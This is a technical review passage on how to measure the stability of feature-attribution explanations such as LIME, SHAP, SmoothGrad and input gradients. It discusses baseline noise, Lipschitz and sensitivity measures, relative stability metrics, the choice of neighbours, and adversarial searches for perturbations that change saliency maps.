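Repeated runs must use the same settings as the test. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* estimated LIME's inherent instability by varying the number of samples from 1,000 to 7,000 and comparing the results with the default of 5,000. Similarity fell by 16% to 28.5% on average, depending on the dataset. But runs with fewer samples are noisier, so these figures don't measure the variation between two runs at the default setting. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) uses a more direct control, drawing a second set of samples from the same local pool.

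Some measures of stability have no baseline for how much explanations vary when nothing is changed. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) defines reliability as 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average distance between explanations before and after a small change. If a method's explanations differ by 0.08 on average when it is rerun with nothing changed, it scores 0.93, so a low score may reflect sampling noise.

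### Subtracting the baseline

Let a and b be the average attributions before and after the perturbation, over all the random draws the method could make. A single run gives A = a + e before it and B = b + e' after it, where e and e' are noise. The squared L2 distance between the two runs is

‖A − B‖² = ‖a − b‖² + 2(a − b)·(e − e') + ‖e − e'‖²

The noise averages to zero, so the middle term does too. If e and e' are independent and have the same total variance V (the sum of the variances of all the scores), the last term averages 2V. Two plain repeats before the perturbation share the same a, so their squared distance also averages 2V. Subtracting it leaves the part due to the perturbation:

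‖a − b‖² = (mean squared distance after perturbation) − (mean squared distance between repeats)

Suppose the root-mean-square distance is 0.10 after the perturbation and 0.08 between repeats. Subtracting the squared distances gives 0.0100 − 0.0064 = 0.0036, and the square root is 0.06. Subtracting the distances without squaring them would give 0.02, which is far too low.

The result is sensitive to errors in the baseline. If the repeats had differed by 0.09 instead of 0.08, it would fall to 0.044. The difference can be negative when the true change is small, in which case the tester has detected no change.

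If the perturbation also alters the amount of noise, the tester can repeat the runs on both sides and subtract the average of the two mean squared distances. The tester can also reduce the noise itself. Averaging 16 runs on each side would cut a baseline distance of 0.08 to 0.02. *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023) reports variance reductions of up to 90% from a correction based on a simpler approximation of the model. A 90% reduction would cut the baseline distance by about two thirds.

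### When the subtraction gives a wrong answer

The formula recovers the distance between an estimator's average outputs before and after the perturbation. If the estimator is biased, this distance equals the change in the intended explanation only when the bias is the same in both cases. Repeated runs can't reveal the bias. When Hwang and colleagues replaced the random background rows with 100 representative points from a clustering algorithm, KernelSHAP became much more consistent between runs. On the borrower data, however, its attributions were roughly three to eight times as far from those computed with the full training data as they were with random rows.

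Rank measures aren't additive the way squared distances are, so subtracting the baseline can hide a real effect. Suppose two features have equal average scores, so repeated runs without a perturbation disagree about the top feature half the time. A perturbation then makes one of them the clear leader. Runs before and after the perturbation also disagree half the time, so subtracting the baseline leaves zero. The tester would find the effect by counting how often that feature ranks first, since it does so in half the runs before the perturbation and all of them after.

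The formula also fails when runs share random seeds, because much of the noise may be identical in both runs and cancel. If it cancels completely, a measured distance of 0.10 needs no correction, and the corrected figure of 0.06 is too low. Patel used the same seeds with and without age bands but different seeds for the baseline. He therefore warns that a LIME change below the baseline still exists but is small compared with run-to-run variation. The shared seeds also explain why LIME's feature rankings agreed better between runs with and without the bands (a median Spearman correlation of at least 0.986) than between plain repeats (0.944).

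Sharing seeds is a good way to detect small changes, provided the tester doesn't also subtract the baseline. But the same seed may not produce the same samples if a perturbation changes the number of words in a text. Hwang and colleagues found that KernelSHAP's seed setting had no effect when it sampled subsets.

### Agreement expected by chance

Repeated runs show how well explanations agree when nothing has changed, and this can be compared with the agreement expected between two unrelated rankings. If both rankings are random and there are d features, each of the top k features in one ranking has a probability of k/d of being in the top k of the other. The expected number in common is k²/d, so the expected top-k overlap, as a fraction of k, is k/d. For the top five, that is 0.5 with ten features and 0.05 with 100.

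The Spearman correlation between two independent random rankings of d features has an expected value of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√(d − 1). With ten features, the standard deviation is 0.33, so a correlation of 0.3 for a single input is weak evidence of agreement.

The two reference points, agreement between repeats and agreement expected by chance, give a scale for judging a result. Suppose top-five overlap is 0.9 between repeats and 0.7 after a perturbation. With ten features, chance overlap is 0.5, so the explanations have lost half of their agreement above chance (0.2 out of 0.4). With 100 features, chance overlap is 0.05, so they have lost less than a quarter (0.2 out of 0.85).

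Real explanations of the same prediction are rarely unrelated, so Hwang and colleagues use milder references than unrelated explanations. They set the threshold for rank measures by simulating noisy copies of one shared ranking, and the threshold for L2 distance by simulating random divisions of a fixed total among the features. Repeated runs often exceeded the top-three threshold but almost never the L2 threshold, so they conclude that L2 distance can hide instability. However, the thresholds were not equally strict. In several settings, any change in the top three features exceeded the top-three threshold. With ten features, their formula puts the lowest L2 threshold at about 0.125, which is large for scores that add up to 0.4.

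A random attribution is a more general control. It ignores the model and the input and draws new scores on every run, which the tester then processes exactly like real ones. This gives a chance level that includes the effects of any rescaling, even for measures without a simple formula. The seed must change between runs, because otherwise the control would return the same scores every time and appear perfectly stable.

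### How much of a ranking to trust

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, used such a control to test how far down a ranking the order is reliable. They ran each method 50 times on each of 50 inputs from four tabular datasets, and estimated the distribution of every feature's score. They then measured how well separated two features' distributions are:

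separation = 1 − (area under both curves) / (area under at least one curve)

The separation is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. An attribution is k-stable if k is the largest number for which every pair among the top k features has a separation of at least 0.9. For two normal distributions with equal spread, a separation of 0.9 requires averages about 2.7 standard deviations apart. If the two scores vary independently, a single run then puts them in the right order about 97% of the time.

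The methods were LIME, SHAP, DiCE and the random control. DiCE looks for changes to the input that would alter the prediction. The table, calculated from the results for a random forest, shows the share of inputs on which each method had a higher k than the random control.

| Method | Churn | Diabetes | Heart | Mobile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP | 100% | 100% | 84% | 98% |
| LIME | 82% | 90% | 80% | 100% |
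| DiCE | 4% | 66% | 36% | 18% |

On the Churn data, DiCE's rankings were almost never more reliable than random ones by this measure. SHAP's scores barely varied on Churn and Diabetes, unlike in the results of Hwang and colleagues, probably because Conti and colleagues kept the background data fixed, which removes a major source of variation.

A set of features can be reliable even when the order of those features is not. On Churn, LIME's top six features were well separated from the rest for about 60% of inputs, but its top four were well separated for only about 30%. A user could therefore trust the set of six more than the set of four.

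Conti and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can give a high separation to two features with the same average score if one varies much more than the other, even though their order is then random.

### Variation from the data and the model

Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, include variation from the training data. They repeatedly draw a bootstrap sample (a random sample with replacement), refit the model, and compute SHAP values for the observations left out. In each run they add up the absolute SHAP values of each feature. Its final score is

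RoSHAP = (1 − P₀) × m²/s

where P₀ is the share of runs in which the total is zero, m is the median of the nonzero totals, and s is the standard deviation of the totals. The score favours features that contribute often, strongly and consistently.

One test of the method used simulated data with 600 observations and 1,000 features, of which only ten were informative. With 1,000 runs, eight of the ten informative features ranked in the top 12, and the lowest ranked 85th. Ten runs also put eight in the top 12, but the lowest fell to 317th. SHAP values from a single fitted model put five in the top 12 and ranked the most informative feature 669th. The comparison doesn't include a plain average of SHAP values over the same 1,000 runs, so the improvement may come from averaging rather than from the method's formula.

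Xiang and colleagues analysed 7,129 gene measurements from 72 leukaemia patients. Models trained on three different splits of the patients all classified every test case correctly, but the models' three most important genes differed.

Software can calculate SHAP values exactly for the tree-based models in these two experiments, so the variation comes mainly from resampling the data and refitting the models, not from noise in the explainer. This variation is relevant to whether a gene matters for leukaemia in general. It is too large a baseline for a test that perturbs the input of one fixed model, because it could conceal a real change.

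Hwang and colleagues measured the two sources of variation separately, by changing the explainer's seed with the model fixed and then the training seed with the explainer fixed. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on datasets of 392 and 988 rows, while the explainer caused more on datasets of about 45,000 rows. When a test involves both sources, the tester can separate them by taking the mean squared distance between explanations of different refitted models and subtracting the mean squared distance between repeats on the same model.

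## Explanation change relative to change in the input, the internal activations or the output

After allowing for baseline variation, a tester still has to account for the size of the perturbation. An attribution that moves by 0.1 after a small change to the input is less stable than one that moves by 0.1 after a large change. Some measures therefore divide the explanation change by the input change, while others fix the size of the perturbation in advance. Later versions divide by the change in the model's internal activations or in its output. All of these measures compare the explanation of an input x with the explanations of nearby inputs x', its neighbours. They keep the model fixed, so the formulas below shorten Φ(x; θ) to Φ(x).

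### The local Lipschitz estimate

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argued that an explanation that is valid for one input should stay roughly the same for similar inputs. People may use a simple explanation in place of the model to predict how the model would respond to slightly different inputs, which works only if the explanation still holds for those inputs.

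Their measure, the local Lipschitz estimate, is the largest ratio of explanation change to input change among the neighbours within a radius ε:

L(x) = max over x' of ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x')‖ / ‖x − x'‖

Both distances are L2, and a higher value means a less stable explanation. If an attribution changes from (0.50, 0.30) to (0.53, 0.34) when one feature rises by 0.1, the ratio is 0.05/0.1, or 0.5. The input gradient of a linear model scores 0. The input gradient of f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(100x) scores about 72 at x = 0, even though the gradient is exact.

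Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for the maximum using Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each trial based on the earlier ones, and let every feature vary by up to 0.1. They allowed 200 evaluations per input, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. Small continuous changes make little sense for categorical data, such as the COMPAS records of criminal defendants, so for those data they took the neighbours from about 600 real test cases.

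In one example from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, an image classifier gave a photograph of a bull mastiff a probability of 0.7308 and a barely altered copy 0.7307, yet the gradient maps looked very different. On handwritten digits, small perturbations changed the explanations from every method, and LIME's changed most. They concluded that methods such as LIME and SHAP are less stable than gradient-based ones.

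Sampling noise may account for part of that difference. Suppose two LIME runs on the same input differ by 0.08. A neighbour 0.01 away would have a ratio of about 8 even if the underlying explanation had not changed, and the ratio would grow without limit as the neighbour came closer. The paper gives no figures for repeated runs on an unchanged input. The ratio also depends on the scale of the scores because it uses L2 distance. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no single value is ideal and that they use the ratio only to compare methods, but the methods they compare return scores on different scales.

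### Maximum and average sensitivity

The ratio can become arbitrarily large for ReLU networks, even without sampling noise, because their gradients jump. The network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has a gradient of 1 below x = 1 and 0 above it. Comparing x = 1.001 with a neighbour just below 1 gives a ratio of about 1,000. At x = 1.000001, the ratio is about a million, though the gradient changes by 1 in both cases.

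Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, avoid this by leaving out the division:

maximum sensitivity(x) = max over x' within r of x of ‖Φ(x') − Φ(x)‖

In the example, maximum sensitivity equals 1 at both points for any radius r that reaches across the jump. It is at most r times the local Lipschitz estimate for the same neighbourhood. Two maximum sensitivities are comparable only if they were measured with the same radius.

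Yeh and colleagues estimated the maximum from 50 random neighbours per image, changing each pixel by at most 0.1. They first scaled every explanation to an L2 norm of 1, so that methods with larger scores would not look less stable. The table shows their averages over 50 images for the gradient multiplied by the input, with and without SmoothGrad.

| Dataset | Without SmoothGrad | With SmoothGrad |
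| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| ImageNet | 1.16 | 0.59 |

For explanations scaled in this way, a distance of 1.15 corresponds to a cosine similarity of only 0.34. Yeh and colleagues report that SmoothGrad improved sensitivity on every dataset, but for this method their CIFAR-10 figures with and without SmoothGrad are identical to two decimal places.

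Fifty random neighbours can easily miss the worst case, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values and random noise seldom points in the direction that changes the explanation most. Some testers therefore search for that direction deliberately. Even random sampling takes a lot of computation. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) calculates that testing 100 images with 50 perturbations each takes a million model evaluations for a method that needs 200 steps per explanation.

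*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) defines an average sensitivity as well as a maximum one. The average describes what a user would typically see. It is the mean distance between Φ(x) and Φ(x'), weighted by the probability of each neighbour x'. If the explanation moves by 0.01 for 49 equally probable neighbours and by 1 for the fiftieth, the average is 0.03, while the maximum, which describes the worst result found, is 1.

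The term "average sensitivity" is not used consistently. Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Lipschitzness and the Stable Rank for Comparing Explanation Models*, define it as the mean of the Lipschitz ratios, so their version does divide by the input change. They object that this measure and the local Lipschitz estimate have no upper limit and give a separate value for each input, although a user choosing between methods wants one number.

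Their alternative starts from astuteness, the probability that two nearby inputs have explanations no more than λ times as far apart as the inputs themselves. They raise λ until the probability reaches 1, rescale the λ axis to run from 0 to 1, and take the area under the curve. This area equals 1 minus the mean ratio divided by the largest ratio. If every pair of inputs has a ratio of 1, the score is 0, the worst possible. If 1% of the pairs have a ratio of 100 instead, the score rises to 0.98. A few very unstable explanations can make a method look more stable, so this score is a poor replacement for the quantities it summarises.

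### Which neighbours to keep

According to an online catalogue of evaluation measures maintained by the German research centre DFKI, measures of this kind differ mainly in how they choose neighbours. A tester can take all inputs within a fixed radius or the nearest few in the dataset. Many testers also keep only neighbours with the same predicted label or similar logits. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe perturbations too slight to change the prediction much, but their formula does not require this. Bhatt and colleagues require f(x') = f(x) in their definition.

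The usual reason for requiring the same label is that an explanation normally concerns the predicted class. Suppose class A has the score 2x and class B the score −2x. At x = 0.01 the model predicts A, and the gradient of A's score is 2. At x = −0.01 it predicts B, and the gradient of B's score is −2. The explanation reverses because it now explains a different score, even though each score's gradient is constant.

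A model can predict the same label for two similar inputs while using different features. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree that splits on its second feature at the root, sending inputs with values of 2.99 and 3.01 down different branches. The branches may rely on entirely different features and still predict the same class. If a correct attribution shifts all its weight from one feature to another, the L2 distance is 1.41 and the Lipschitz ratio is about 71. *ExSum* concludes that robustness generally conflicts with correctness, though it adds that erratic models are harder to understand because their behaviour has fewer general patterns.

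Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also ask whether an explanation should be stable if the model is not, and answer that it depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone debugging a model needs to see everything that influenced the output, including background noise. If the goal is instead to learn about the subject the model was trained on, a user may want only the influences that persist across nearby inputs, and may reasonably want the explanation to be more stable than the model.

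### Dividing by the change in activations or output

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* that an explanation should change when the model's behaviour changes, even if the predicted label stays the same. Their example is a small network that separates two rings of points. All the perturbed copies of a point kept its predicted class, but some produced hidden-layer activations that were far from the original's and similar to those of the other class. If explanation change were measured relative to input change alone, a large explanation change at these points would count as a fault in the explanation method.

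They propose three measures, each a maximum over neighbours with the same predicted label. The numerator is always the proportional change in the explanation:

N = ‖(Φ(x) − Φ(x')) / Φ(x)‖

The division inside the norm is element by element, so each feature's change counts as a fraction of its original score. The denominators differ:

- Relative input stability (RIS): N / max(‖(x − x') / x‖, ε_min)
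- Relative representation stability (RRS): N / max(‖(h(x) − h(x')) / h(x)‖, ε_min), where h is the list of activations in a hidden layer
- Relative output stability (ROS): N / max(‖z(x) − z(x')‖, ε_min), where z is the logits

The small constant ε_min stops the denominator from reaching zero. Despite the names, high values mean low stability. RRS requires access to the model's internal activations, while ROS requires only its logits. ROS divides by the absolute change in the logits, whereas the other two use proportional changes.

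Agarwal and colleagues tested the measures on three tabular datasets: 1,000 German bank clients classified as good or bad credit risks, 18,876 US defendants in the COMPAS data, and 48,842 people in the Adult income data. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer. They drew 100 random points from each test set and generated 50 perturbations per point. Continuous features received Gaussian noise, and binary features received random draws with a probability of 0.03, chosen to change only a few of them. The explanation methods were the input gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME, SHAP and a random control that drew its scores from a normal distribution.

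No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad was the most stable by RRS and ROS, beating the others by 12.7% on average. This may be partly because it averaged over noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, similar to the noise used to create the neighbours. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves an upper bound on SmoothGrad's Lipschitz constant that halves when the standard deviation of its noise doubles.

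Every method had a lower median RIS than RRS or ROS. The three denominators measure different things, so the lower RIS does not mean that the explanations were more stable with respect to the input. For example, if a perturbation changes the input by 5% and the logits by 0.01, the same explanation change gives an ROS five times as high as the RIS.

Because ROS and RRS divide by the change in the model's logits and hidden activations, respectively, they can depend on choices that don't affect what the model computes. If the logits stay the same while the explanation changes by 10%, ROS is 0.1/ε_min, which is 100 if the tester sets ε_min to 0.001 and 10,000 if the tester sets it to 0.00001. Adding a hidden neuron that reacts strongly to the input but has an outgoing weight of zero leaves the network's function and gradients the same. But the hidden activations now change more, so RRS falls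 and every explanation method looks more stable.

### When a percentage misleads

Agarwal and colleagues used proportional changes so that they could compare methods with very different score sizes. But taking the proportions feature by feature lets an unimportant feature dominate the result. Suppose the input moves from (1, 1) to (1.01, 1) and the explanation moves from (0.5, 0.001) to (0.5, 0.011). The second feature's score grows elevenfold, although the feature is negligible both before and after the change.

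The explanation and the input both changed by 0.01, so the Lipschitz ratio is 1. For RIS, the second score rose by 0.010 from 0.001, a proportional change of 10. Dividing this by the input's proportional change of 0.01 gives an RIS of 1,000.

If the same input change had instead halved the main score, giving (0.25, 0.001), the Lipschitz ratio would be 25 but RIS would be only 50. That is one-twentieth of the RIS for the tiny change to the minor feature, even though the main feature would have lost half its score.

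A simple remedy is to divide the size of the whole change in the explanation by the size of the whole explanation, and to do the same for the input. The first example then gives (0.01/0.5)/(0.01/1.414), or about 2.8, and the second gives about 71. This keeps the comparison between methods fair without letting near-zero scores dominate the result.

The formula also fails when a score is exactly zero, as happens when LIME keeps only a few features. The constant ε_min prevents division by zero in the denominator, but the numerator still divides by Φ(x). For the random control, the ratio of two independent normal scores follows a Cauchy distribution, which has no finite mean. A few near-zero draws can produce very large values, so medians are a safer summary than averages.

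Agarwal and colleagues also derive an inequality between RIS and RRS, and none of their measured values violated it. But the proof replaces ‖(x − x')/x‖ with ‖x − x'‖/‖x‖, which can be very different. If x = (1, 0.001) and x' differs from it only by 0.001 in the second value, the first expression equals 1 and the second is about 0.001.

*DynSHAP* (2026), which explains predictions of survival over time, reports a log RIS of 3.49 on a sparse dataset. If the logarithm is natural, the relative change in the explanation was about 33 times that in the input. The paper suggests that the model may have overfitted, making its predictions change drastically with any perturbation. Near-zero attributions could produce the same figure even if the model's predictions were stable. Reporting the change in output beside the RIS would help to distinguish these two causes. The paper notes that the literature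 considers this range stable, but a threshold taken from other datasets is a poor guide because RIS depends so heavily on the smallest attribution scores.

### A constant explanation gets a perfect score

An explanation function that returns (1, 1, …, 1) for every input always has an explanation change of zero. It therefore gets the best possible scores, which are zero for the local Lipschitz estimate, both kinds of sensitivity, RIS, RRS and ROS, and 1 for the stability score of Sengupta and colleagues. Choosing the neighbours more carefully cannot change these scores, since the explanation is the same for all of them.

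Dividing by the model's change does not help detect explanations that change too little either. Agarwal and colleagues want explanations to vary when the model's behaviour does, but their measures are high only when an explanation changes too much. An explanation that stays the same while the activations and logits change a great deal scores zero, because the measures allow for justified change but do not require it.

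A method can benefit without giving completely constant explanations. Multiplying any attribution by 0.1 and then adding 0.9 to every score keeps the order of the features but reduces the local Lipschitz estimate and the unscaled sensitivities by 90%. In the earlier example, (0.5, 0.001) becomes (0.95, 0.9001) and (0.5, 0.011) becomes (0.95, 0.9011), so RIS falls from 1,000 to 0.11.

Explanations can also be stable because the model returns the same output for every input. Its gradient is then zero everywhere, and a constant explanation is correct. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) warns that a model might reach maximal attribution robustness only after its accuracy has fallen to chance, and therefore reports accuracy alongside robustness.

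Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that a constant explanation minimises sensitivity, but they defend reducing sensitivity moderately. Their example is a function of two features, a and b, whose output rises with a alone in some strips of the input space and with b alone in the strips between them. At (20, 11.9) the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), which gives b no importance. At (20, 12.1) the output is 16.1 and the gradient is (0, 1). Yet raising b from 11.9 to 15.9 raises the output from 16 to 18. Averaging the gradient over a wide area gives roughly (0.5, 0.5), which is more stable and correctly predicts that rise.

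As with the rippled function, the gradient is exact only for very small steps. Yeh and colleagues therefore measured both sensitivity and infidelity, and found that modest smoothing usually lowered both. A constant explanation would generally fail the infidelity test, because it predicts that a given change has the same effect on every input.

### Keeping only neighbours with similar logits

A poor stability score may reflect the model as much as the explanation method. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) shows that locally smooth models tend to have locally stable explanations, so the same method can score well on one model and badly on another. In *Rethinking Robustness* (2025), Kiourti, Singh and colleagues tried to remove the model's influence by changing which inputs count as neighbours.

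They point out that inputs that look alike to a person may not be alike to the model. In one example, they added uniform noise to the pixels of an image. The model misclassified about 50% of the noisy copies when the noise was up to 0.05, and 85% when it was up to 0.06. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.04, it classified only about 25 of 1,000 copies correctly. A tester who kept only copies with the original label would discard most of the sample, and how much was left would depend on small changes in the noise level.

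Kiourti and colleagues accept x' as a neighbour only if it meets two conditions:

|z_y(x) − z_y(x')| ≤ δ and ‖x − x'‖ ≤ ρ

Here z_y is the logit of the class predicted for x. The measure, output-similarity robustness, is the average L2 distance between Φ(x) and Φ(x') over such neighbours, so lower values are better.

To find the neighbours, they train a generative adversarial network (GAN) for each image. The generator produces images from random numbers, and the discriminator learns to tell these from about 1,500 copies of the original. The training objective also has terms for the logit and the predicted class. Without the logit term, the ideal generator would return the original image every time, so every explanation method would appear perfectly stable.

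One study compared about eight attribution methods on two models per dataset, one trained properly and the other for only one or two passes through the data. Their accuracies were 99.1% and about 69% on MNIST, 83.9% and 56.9% on CIFAR-10, and 94.5% and 76.5% on chest X-rays. Output-similarity robustness ranked the methods in the same order on both models.

The older sensitivity measure of Bhatt and colleagues, which takes neighbours from the dataset, did not:

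| Dataset | Method | Rank on the good model | Rank on the bad model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | SmoothGrad | Second | First |
| CIFAR-10 | Integrated Gradients | Last | Fourth |
| Chest X-rays | Guided Backpropagation (a modified gradient) | Third | Last |

Kiourti and colleagues take the consistent order as evidence that their measure reflects the explanation methods and not the quality of the model. The result is compatible with that, but consistency alone is weak evidence, because ranking the methods alphabetically would also give the same order on every model. It is also not obvious that the order should be the same, since the two models compute different functions, and one method may be more stable than another on one function and less stable on the other.

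Using absolute L2 distance could itself make the order consistent. Suppose one method gives scores with a total size of 100 that change by 1%, and another gives scores with a total size of 0.1 that change to an unrelated pattern. The distances are 1 and about 0.14, so the second method looks far more stable. If the methods' scales differ in the same way on both models, the methods will rank in the same order on both. Scale can't be the only reason, because the older measure also used L2 distance and did reorder the methods. Repeating the comparison with every explanation scaled to the same size would show how much scale matters.

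The neighbours are also less similar in output than the definition suggests. Kiourti and colleagues deliberately chose a high δ, and the generated images they show allow a logit difference of 5. With two classes and the other logit fixed at 0, a fall from 5 to 0 lowers the probability from 0.993 to 0.5. The training objective, as printed, also penalises the generator when the logit has fallen by less than δ, which pushes images away from the original output. The generator therefore favours some of the permitted neighbours, and a different generator might favour others.

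Training one generator per image adds a source of variation that a tester would have to measure by retraining the generator. Training takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and three minutes for an X-ray, so 1,000 X-rays would require 50 hours of training before the tester computed any explanations.

SmoothGrad was the second most stable method in this study but had the lowest fidelity. Kiourti and colleagues measured fidelity as the correlation between the scores of a set of pixels and the fall in output when those pixels are replaced with a baseline value. They suggest that there may be a trade-off between stability and fidelity. This seems to contradict Yeh and colleagues, who found that smoothing usually improved both.

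The two studies measured different things, however. SmoothGrad averages gradients, which give the effect, per unit, of a small change in each pixel. The fidelity test scores explanations on how well they give each pixel's contribution relative to the baseline, which Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input are designed to do. For this reason, Yeh and colleagues recommend separate comparisons for these two kinds of explanation. SmoothGrad's low score may come partly from this mismatch, so it does not show that stability reduced SmoothGrad's fidelity.

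### A full acceptance rule from intrusion detection

A tester can also restrict the output change without training a generator, by creating simple perturbations and rejecting those that change the output too much. Tolay (2026) did this in *Beyond Detection Accuracy* for models that classify network traffic from household and industrial devices as benign or as an attack. He explained their predictions with TreeSHAP, which calculates SHAP values efficiently for tree-based models. A rerun of his main test gave identical results, so sampling noise was not a concern.

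Tolay started with 50 benign and 50 attack records and made ten candidate neighbours for each:

1. He changed only nine of the 39 features, all continuous traffic statistics such as packet rate and average size. Protocol labels, flags and counts stayed the same.
2. The noise for each feature had a scale of 1% of its interquartile range, the width of the middle half of its values in the validation data.
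3. He clipped the new values to the range between the 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles and did not allow negative values.
4. He accepted a candidate only if the predicted class was unchanged and the predicted probability of an attack had moved by at most 0.05.
5. He kept at most five accepted candidates per record and model.

He then averaged the results within each record before averaging across records, because perturbations of the same record are not independent. The normalised L1 change in the table measures how much the scores changed relative to their size.

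| Model | Accepted pairs (of 500 possible) | Top-5 Jaccard | Spearman | Cosine | Normalised L1 change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | 480 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| Random forest | 471 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| XGBoost | 463 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.19 |

XGBoost, which adds together many small trees, had the least stable set of top five features, although its cosine similarity matched the decision tree's. Explanation change also differed greatly between classes. For the decision tree, the normalised L1 change was 0.28 for attacks and 0.05 for benign traffic. The median change across the decision tree's accepted pairs was 0.04, far below the average of 0.16. We would expect this from a tree, because its output and explanation stay the same until a perturbation crosses a split.

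The rule makes the test easy to reproduce, but it probably also makes the results look more stable. It leaves out one record for the random forest and two for XGBoost because they had no accepted neighbours. The model's output changes quickly around such records, and the explanation may well do so too. Because Tolay stopped at five acceptances, the counts in the table do not give the share of candidates that failed. Reporting that share would show how much of each neighbourhood the test covers. Tolay acknowledges that the perturbed records may not represent realistic traffic. For example, if all the packets in a record have the same size, adding noise to each statistic separately can push the minimum size above the average.

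The limit of 0.05 is also looser for XGBoost than for the other two models. TreeSHAP explains the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), for XGBoost, but the probability for the decision tree and the random forest. Raising the probability from 0.50 to 0.55 changes the log-odds by 0.2. Raising it from 0.99 to 0.9999 is also within the limit, but changes the log-odds by 4.6, and the sum of the attributions must change by the same amount. Some of XGBoost's apparent instability may therefore be a correct response to a change in its output. Applying the limit to the log-odds would remove that ambiguity.

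## Searching for the input perturbation that changes the explanation most

Random neighbours show how far an explanation usually moves. A tester may also want to know how far it could move, for example because someone with a stake in the explanation can choose the input. That is an optimisation problem. The tester looks for the perturbation δ that does the following:

maximise d_exp(Φ(x), Φ(x + δ))

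subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and the same predicted class for x and x + δ

Some testers also require the model's scores to stay nearly the same. The search starts at or near x and takes small steps in whichever direction increases the explanation change fastest. It can stop at a local maximum, so the change it finds is a lower bound on the largest possible change.

### Why random neighbours miss the worst case

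The argument is simplest for the input gradient. The Hessian H is the table of second derivatives, Hᵢⱼ = ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ, and each entry is the rate at which the score of feature i changes as feature j changes. For a small step δ, adding up the effects of all the features gives

∂f/∂xᵢ(x + δ) − ∂f/∂xᵢ(x) ≈ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ δⱼ

or, in short, gradient change ≈ Hδ. The rippled function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(100x) has a second derivative of −100 at x = 0.0157. A step of 0.001 should therefore lower its gradient by 0.1, and the exact figure is 0.0998.

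With many features, the direction of the step matters as well as its length. A Hessian has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which it multiplies a step by a number, the eigenvalue. Suppose an input has 10,000 features and the Hessian has one eigenvalue of 10 and the rest 0. A step of length 0.1 along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 10 changes the gradient by 1. A random step of the same length is spread over all 10,000 directions, so typically only about a hundredth of its length (1/√10,000) lies along that eigenvector, and the gradient changes by about 0.01.

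Drawing more random steps hardly helps. The best of 50 would change the gradient by about 0.025, and fewer than one random direction in 10⁶⁰⁰ would produce even half the worst-case change.

The gap between the searched and sampled results depends on how the curvature is distributed across directions. For a random step, the root-mean-square gradient change is the step length times √(Σλ²/d), where the λ are the Hessian's eigenvalues and d is the number of features. If all 10,000 eigenvalues were 10, every step of length 0.1 would change the gradient by 1, and searching would find no larger change than sampling. A large gap therefore suggests that the explanation is sensitive in only a few directions.

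### The first searches on image classifiers

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, first showed that such directions exist in real image classifiers. They used 512 ImageNet photographs that a small network, SqueezeNet, classified correctly, and allowed each pixel value to change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They tested the input gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those for a reference image and passes the differences back to the pixels. They took the absolute values of the scores and scaled each map to sum to 1, so changes in the overall size of the scores did not count.

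The control experiment moved every pixel value up or down by 8 at random. After this change, less than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000, on average, for all three methods. The searches reduced the overlap much further without changing any predicted label or noticeably changing the model's confidence. Explanations from Integrated Gradients were the hardest to change.

Ghorbani and colleagues also measured how far the map's centre of mass shifted, which matched their own impression of visible change better than overlap or rank correlation did. Random noise shifted it little, because the noise disturbed the maps locally but didn't change their overall shape. The perturbations found by search shifted it substantially. In one example, the map for a correctly classified trailer truck moved to a cloud above the truck.

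They extended the test to influence functions, which explain a prediction by scoring how much each training image contributed to it. The model told roses from sunflowers with 97.5% accuracy. After a perturbation of size 8, only two of the five most influential training images remained in the top five on average, and the rankings before and after were essentially uncorrelated. Random noise of about size 10 left a rank correlation of 0.8. For one perturbed sunflower image, the model became even more confident in the label "sunflower", but the most influential training images changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses.

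To explain these results, Ghorbani and colleagues analysed a model with a single unit, f(x) = g(w·x). Its gradient is g'(w·x) times w, and a small step changes every feature's score by the same proportion:

(w·δ) × g''(w·x) / g'(w·x)

The contributions to w·δ all add up if each δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as wᵢ, but mostly cancel if the signs are random. For weights of equal size, the difference is a factor of √d, or about 390 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. This model accounts for only part of the experiment, because every score changes by the same proportion and a map scaled to add up to 1 would therefore stay the same. The relative importance of pixels can change only if the network combines several units with different weights.

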